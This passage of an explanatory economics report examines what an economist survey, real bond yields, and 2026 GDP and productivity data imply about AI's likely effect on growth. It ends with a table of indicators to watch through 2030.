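Disagreement about the economic effects of a given level of AI was about fifty times as large as disagreement that came from expecting different levels of AI. Both were much smaller than the uncertainty individual economists reported.

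The result depends on these economists' view that AI has little effect on growth. The quarter most confident in rapid progress gave it a probability of at least 20%, and the least confident quarter gave it at most 6.7%. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, that 13-point difference in probability changes the growth forecast by only 0.13 points. If rapid progress instead raised growth from 2.5% to 30%, the same difference would change the forecast by 3.7 points. Disagreement about capability would matter much more among people who accept the explosive-growth argument, few of whom were in the survey.

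Some disagreement about AI may also have been counted as disagreement about the economy. Each scenario combines programming, research and robotics, so two respondents could imagine quite different machines for the same scenario. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. But the scenarios don't cover AI after 2030, so two economists forecasting the late 2040s could agree completely about AI in 2030 and still disagree about the next twenty years of progress.

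### Does the rapid scenario test the explosive-growth argument?

Erdil and Besiroglu's main argument assumes that machines can replace workers throughout the economy. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at "most" cognitive and physical tasks, but the share is not specified. Assuming displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, the ceiling formula for weak links allows output to rise about four- to sixfold if "most" means 60%, and 27- to 100-fold if it means 90%.

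The scenario requires only that AI cost no more than a person, while Erdil and Besiroglu's argument for explosive growth without new technology requires AI workers that cost around $15,000 each.

Even so, the scenario assumes highly capable AI. Machines that turn years of research into days would have two decades to become cheaper and take over more tasks before the last forecast period ends. Davidson gave about a 60% chance that such AI eventually leads to explosive growth, whereas the typical economist in the survey gives only a 10% chance of growth above 7% in the late 2040s. The survey therefore shows that economists expect highly capable AI to have moderate effects by 2050. Finding out what they think of the explosive-growth argument itself would require asking about machines that do every task at a fraction of today's wages, and about dates after 2050.

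The economists' reasons matter more than their median forecast. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter summary of the survey, lists slow adoption, an ageing population, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. Several economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. That last reason carries little weight, since no developed economy has had machine workers. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to past growth because the survey displayed historical data prominently.

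A related survey in February 2026 gave some evidence that new information about AI barely changes these forecasts. Its respondents thought rapid progress was more likely than the main survey's respondents did, but their economic forecasts were about the same.

### What interest rates imply

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations may be better informed. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that fear of a catastrophe and expectations of very fast growth should both raise real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who think they may not be alive. If fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to pay more. A simple version of the theory is

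*r* ≈ *ρ* + *γ* × *g* + *q*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected yearly growth of consumption and *q* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe. *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If *γ* is 2, a common assumption, then one more percentage point of expected growth raises the interest rate by two points.

In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. This is a strong argument against near-certainty but a weaker one against a substantial chance. After ten years of 30% growth, people would be 14 times richer, and with *γ* at 2 an extra dollar would be worth less than 1% as much to them. A bond that pays out in that future is worth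 almost nothing to its buyer today. If the chance of such a future within 30 years is *P*, the bond's price falls by roughly the fraction *P*, and its yearly yield rises by about

−ln(1 − *P*) / 30

A 10% chance adds only 0.35 percentage points to the 30-year yield, a 50% chance adds 2.3 points and a 90% chance adds 7.7.

The US government sells bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields measure real interest rates directly. The 30-year real yield was 3.19% on 23 November 2026, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on a German investment site. If the yield would have been 3% without AI, investors saw about a 6% chance of either explosive growth or catastrophe within 30 years, compared with about 30% if it would have been 2%. Nobody knows the yield without AI to within one percentage point, so we can't use bond yields to choose between these estimates. Bond yields also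 provide almost no information about the second half of the century.

### Objections and recent movements

The theory assumes that a dollar is worth less to people once they are richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that this depends on the kind of growth. The assumption is reasonable if growth only means more of today's goods. But people might save more, not less, if they expected to be able to buy something that doesn't exist yet, such as a treatment that adds thirty healthy years.

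People may also save for fear of being left behind. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy where income shifts from workers to AI labour, and each household's share of that labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. In the model, competition for wealth raises interest rates substantially beforehand. A low rate would then be even stronger evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon. Uncertainty, however, lowers rates, because people who can't tell whether AI will make them rich or unemployed have a reason to save.

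US interest rates have so far tended to fall around major AI releases. Andrews and Farboodi (*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, 2026) studied US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released major models. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

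In the simplest version of the theory, the average release cut investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Thirty such cuts to the growth forecast would add up to about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. Good news about AI may move wealth to rich people who save more of it, or make government debt safer by raising expected tax revenue. Either could lower yields even while investors expect faster growth. The study is good evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but it doesn't show how much growth they expect.

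Estimates of the long-run real interest rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, mostly between 2021 and 2023. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, added up the changes in the three days around each of 26 AI release dates and found that the rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News of model releases therefore doesn't explain the rise. This method would miss any gradual change in investors' expectations between releases, and the data end in September 2025.

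Real yields have risen sharply since then. The US 10-year real yield reached 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). In late November it was about one percentage point higher than a year earlier, and an auction that month produced the highest 10-year real yield since July 2002. Yasmin's *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (2026) reports that Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank thinks investors may be anticipating an AI productivity boom.

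If AI explained all of that one-point rise, investors might have raised their forecast of growth by half a percentage point a year, or their estimate of the chance of an extreme outcome within ten years by about nine percentage points. But the rise could have more ordinary causes. The Federal Reserve was expected to raise rates in December, government debt is growing, and AI companies have begun borrowing heavily to build data centres. Such borrowing pushes rates up whether or not the investment pays off. The 10-year real yield reached its record of 4.41% in January 2000, near the end of the internet boom, and no lasting change in growth followed.

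### Growth and productivity in 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts how much the quarterly rate swings, from 0.1% at the start of 2025 to 4% in the next quarter and down to 0.2% at the end of that year. Forecasters expect growth of 2.6% for 2026 as a whole and between 1.9% and 2.5% for 2027, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026).

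Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is closer to what the forecasts are about. It rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). ANI's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports average growth of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. An extra 0.7 points a year adds about 5% to output over seven years. But the period starts three years before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't be the whole cause.

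People probably still use AI too little for it to have raised productivity much. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI assisted with 3.35% of American work hours in 2024, while Bick, Blandin and Deming put the figure at no more than 7% late that year. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people used AI for about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. Their figure is lower because it counts the work done with AI rather than the hours in which people used it. They assume that labour receives 60% of income and that AI raises productivity by 35% to 57% on each task where it is used. On those assumptions, they roughly estimate that AI has raised overall productivity by 0.25% to 0.4% in the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, or about 0.1 percentage points a year.

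### Building data centres and using AI

A new data centre adds to GDP when a company builds it, even if nobody ever uses it. AI raises productivity only later, when people produce more with the same hours and equipment. Heavy construction can therefore look like an AI growth boom before AI has raised productivity.

Kiplinger's *The AI Boom Is Fueling The Economy* puts total spending on AI construction and equipment since 2023 at $2 trillion and says spending will soon reach 3% to 5% of American GDP. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle spent $448 billion on capital projects in 2025. In July, analysts forecast AI spending of $730 billion for 2026, which would be an increase of about $280 billion, or 0.9% of a $30 trillion economy.

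Investment in AI chips and data centres adds less than 0.9 percentage points to American GDP growth, because many of the chips come from abroad and some of the data centres are in other countries. Imports don't add to GDP. The investment still accounts for a considerable part of the 2.6% growth, and possibly more than AI's users have contributed so far.

Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies spent $1.1 trillion every year from 2027 to 2030, as some analysts expect, the economy would keep the higher level of construction but get no further growth from it. This is one reason forecasters expect growth to slow in 2027. Economists at JPMorgan, quoted by The Business Times, describe an economy that "flies on one engine" and expect only a mild slowdown in AI spending. Economists at Bank of America warn that a collapse in that spending could raise the risk of recession.

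The same problem affects labour productivity. A worker with more computing equipment produces more per hour, even if nobody has found a better way to do the job. Total factor productivity subtracts the contribution of extra equipment, so it is a better measure of whether AI is improving how people work. It has grown by about 1% a year over the past five years, which is close to normal.

### Why the figures can stay modest for years

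A firm that reorganises around AI can become less productive at first. Suppose it has 100 employees and moves five of them to redesigning its procedures. Its sales may fall by 5% while those five work on changes that will benefit the firm for decades. Statisticians would count a new machine as investment, but they mostly treat the redesign as a running cost. As a result, the productivity figures are too low during the change and look especially good afterwards.

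GDP also misses some of the benefits. A free chatbot that answers a legal question adds nothing directly to GDP, and if it replaces a paid consultation, GDP falls. These benefits may be large for some people but are probably still small relative to the economy. If 100 million Americans each got $500 a year of value they didn't pay for, the total would be $50 billion, less than 0.2% of GDP. Explosive growth would still show up in GDP before long, because an economy that doubled every two and a half years would also need far more electricity, steel and transport.

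Even a perfect measurement of AI's current effect on output would be of little help in predicting its future effect. Suppose AI has raised output by 0.4% as of 2026. That gain would reach 3.2% in 2056 if it doubled every ten years, or 6.4% in 2030 if it doubled every year. In 2027, the faster path would add 0.4 points to growth and the slower one almost nothing, a difference too small to notice in ordinary data. In 2030, the faster path would add about three points, which would be hard to miss.

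Random variation makes smaller changes even slower to detect. If growth typically differs from its trend by one percentage point in a given year, a five-year average has an error of almost half a point. A one-point increase in growth would take around four or five years to stand out clearly.

### Readings to watch

The economists' forecasts in the survey are useful benchmarks for 2030. The figures are medians, and the growth rates are five-year averages.

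| Reading | Recent level | Forecast for 2030 | Forecast for 2030, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Growth in output per hour | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Growth in total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.35% (2024) | 10% | 24% |
| AI's share of US electricity | 1% (2024) | 4% | 7.4% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62% | 61% | 59% |

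GDP growth will probably be one of the least useful of these, because its two forecasts differ by only 0.8 percentage points, less than twice the likely error in a five-year average. The two forecasts for assisted hours differ by more than a factor of two and could help distinguish the views of Narayanan and Kapoor from those of Jones. If AI keeps improving but people use it for only about a tenth of their working hours in 2030, slow adoption is the better explanation for modest growth. If they use it for a quarter of their hours and productivity still grows by 2% a year, adoption is no longer the main obstacle, and weak links become a more likely cause.

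A slowdown in construction would provide another test, perhaps as early as 2027 or 2028. If AI investment levelled off and total factor productivity kept speeding up, the gains would have to come from better ways of working, and AI would be the obvious explanation. If productivity growth fell back to 1.5% a year, much of the recent improvement would probably have been due to the building boom or to causes unrelated to AI.

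Evidence for an intelligence explosion should appear in AI research before it appears in GDP. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so it will be clear by the end of 2028 whether that forecast was on time. The economic sign would be a rapid fall in the cost of finished work, faster than falling chip prices alone could explain.

The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for growth in 2030 range from 2.4% to 15.4%, far enough apart to distinguish using official figures by early 2031. But even 10% growth would not settle the disagreement between Jones and the supporters of explosive growth, because growth could also reach that rate by about 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario. To settle it, economists would need to see whether growth keeps accelerating while people still do some of the essential work, or stalls until machines can do that work too.

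Slow growth in 2030 would be strong evidence against forecasts of a transformation this decade, but weak evidence against forecasts of one later in the century, because Jones and Tonetti's long-run paths look alike for most of that time. Rapid growth would be much more informative, provided it lasted for several years after companies stopped increasing their spending on data centres.
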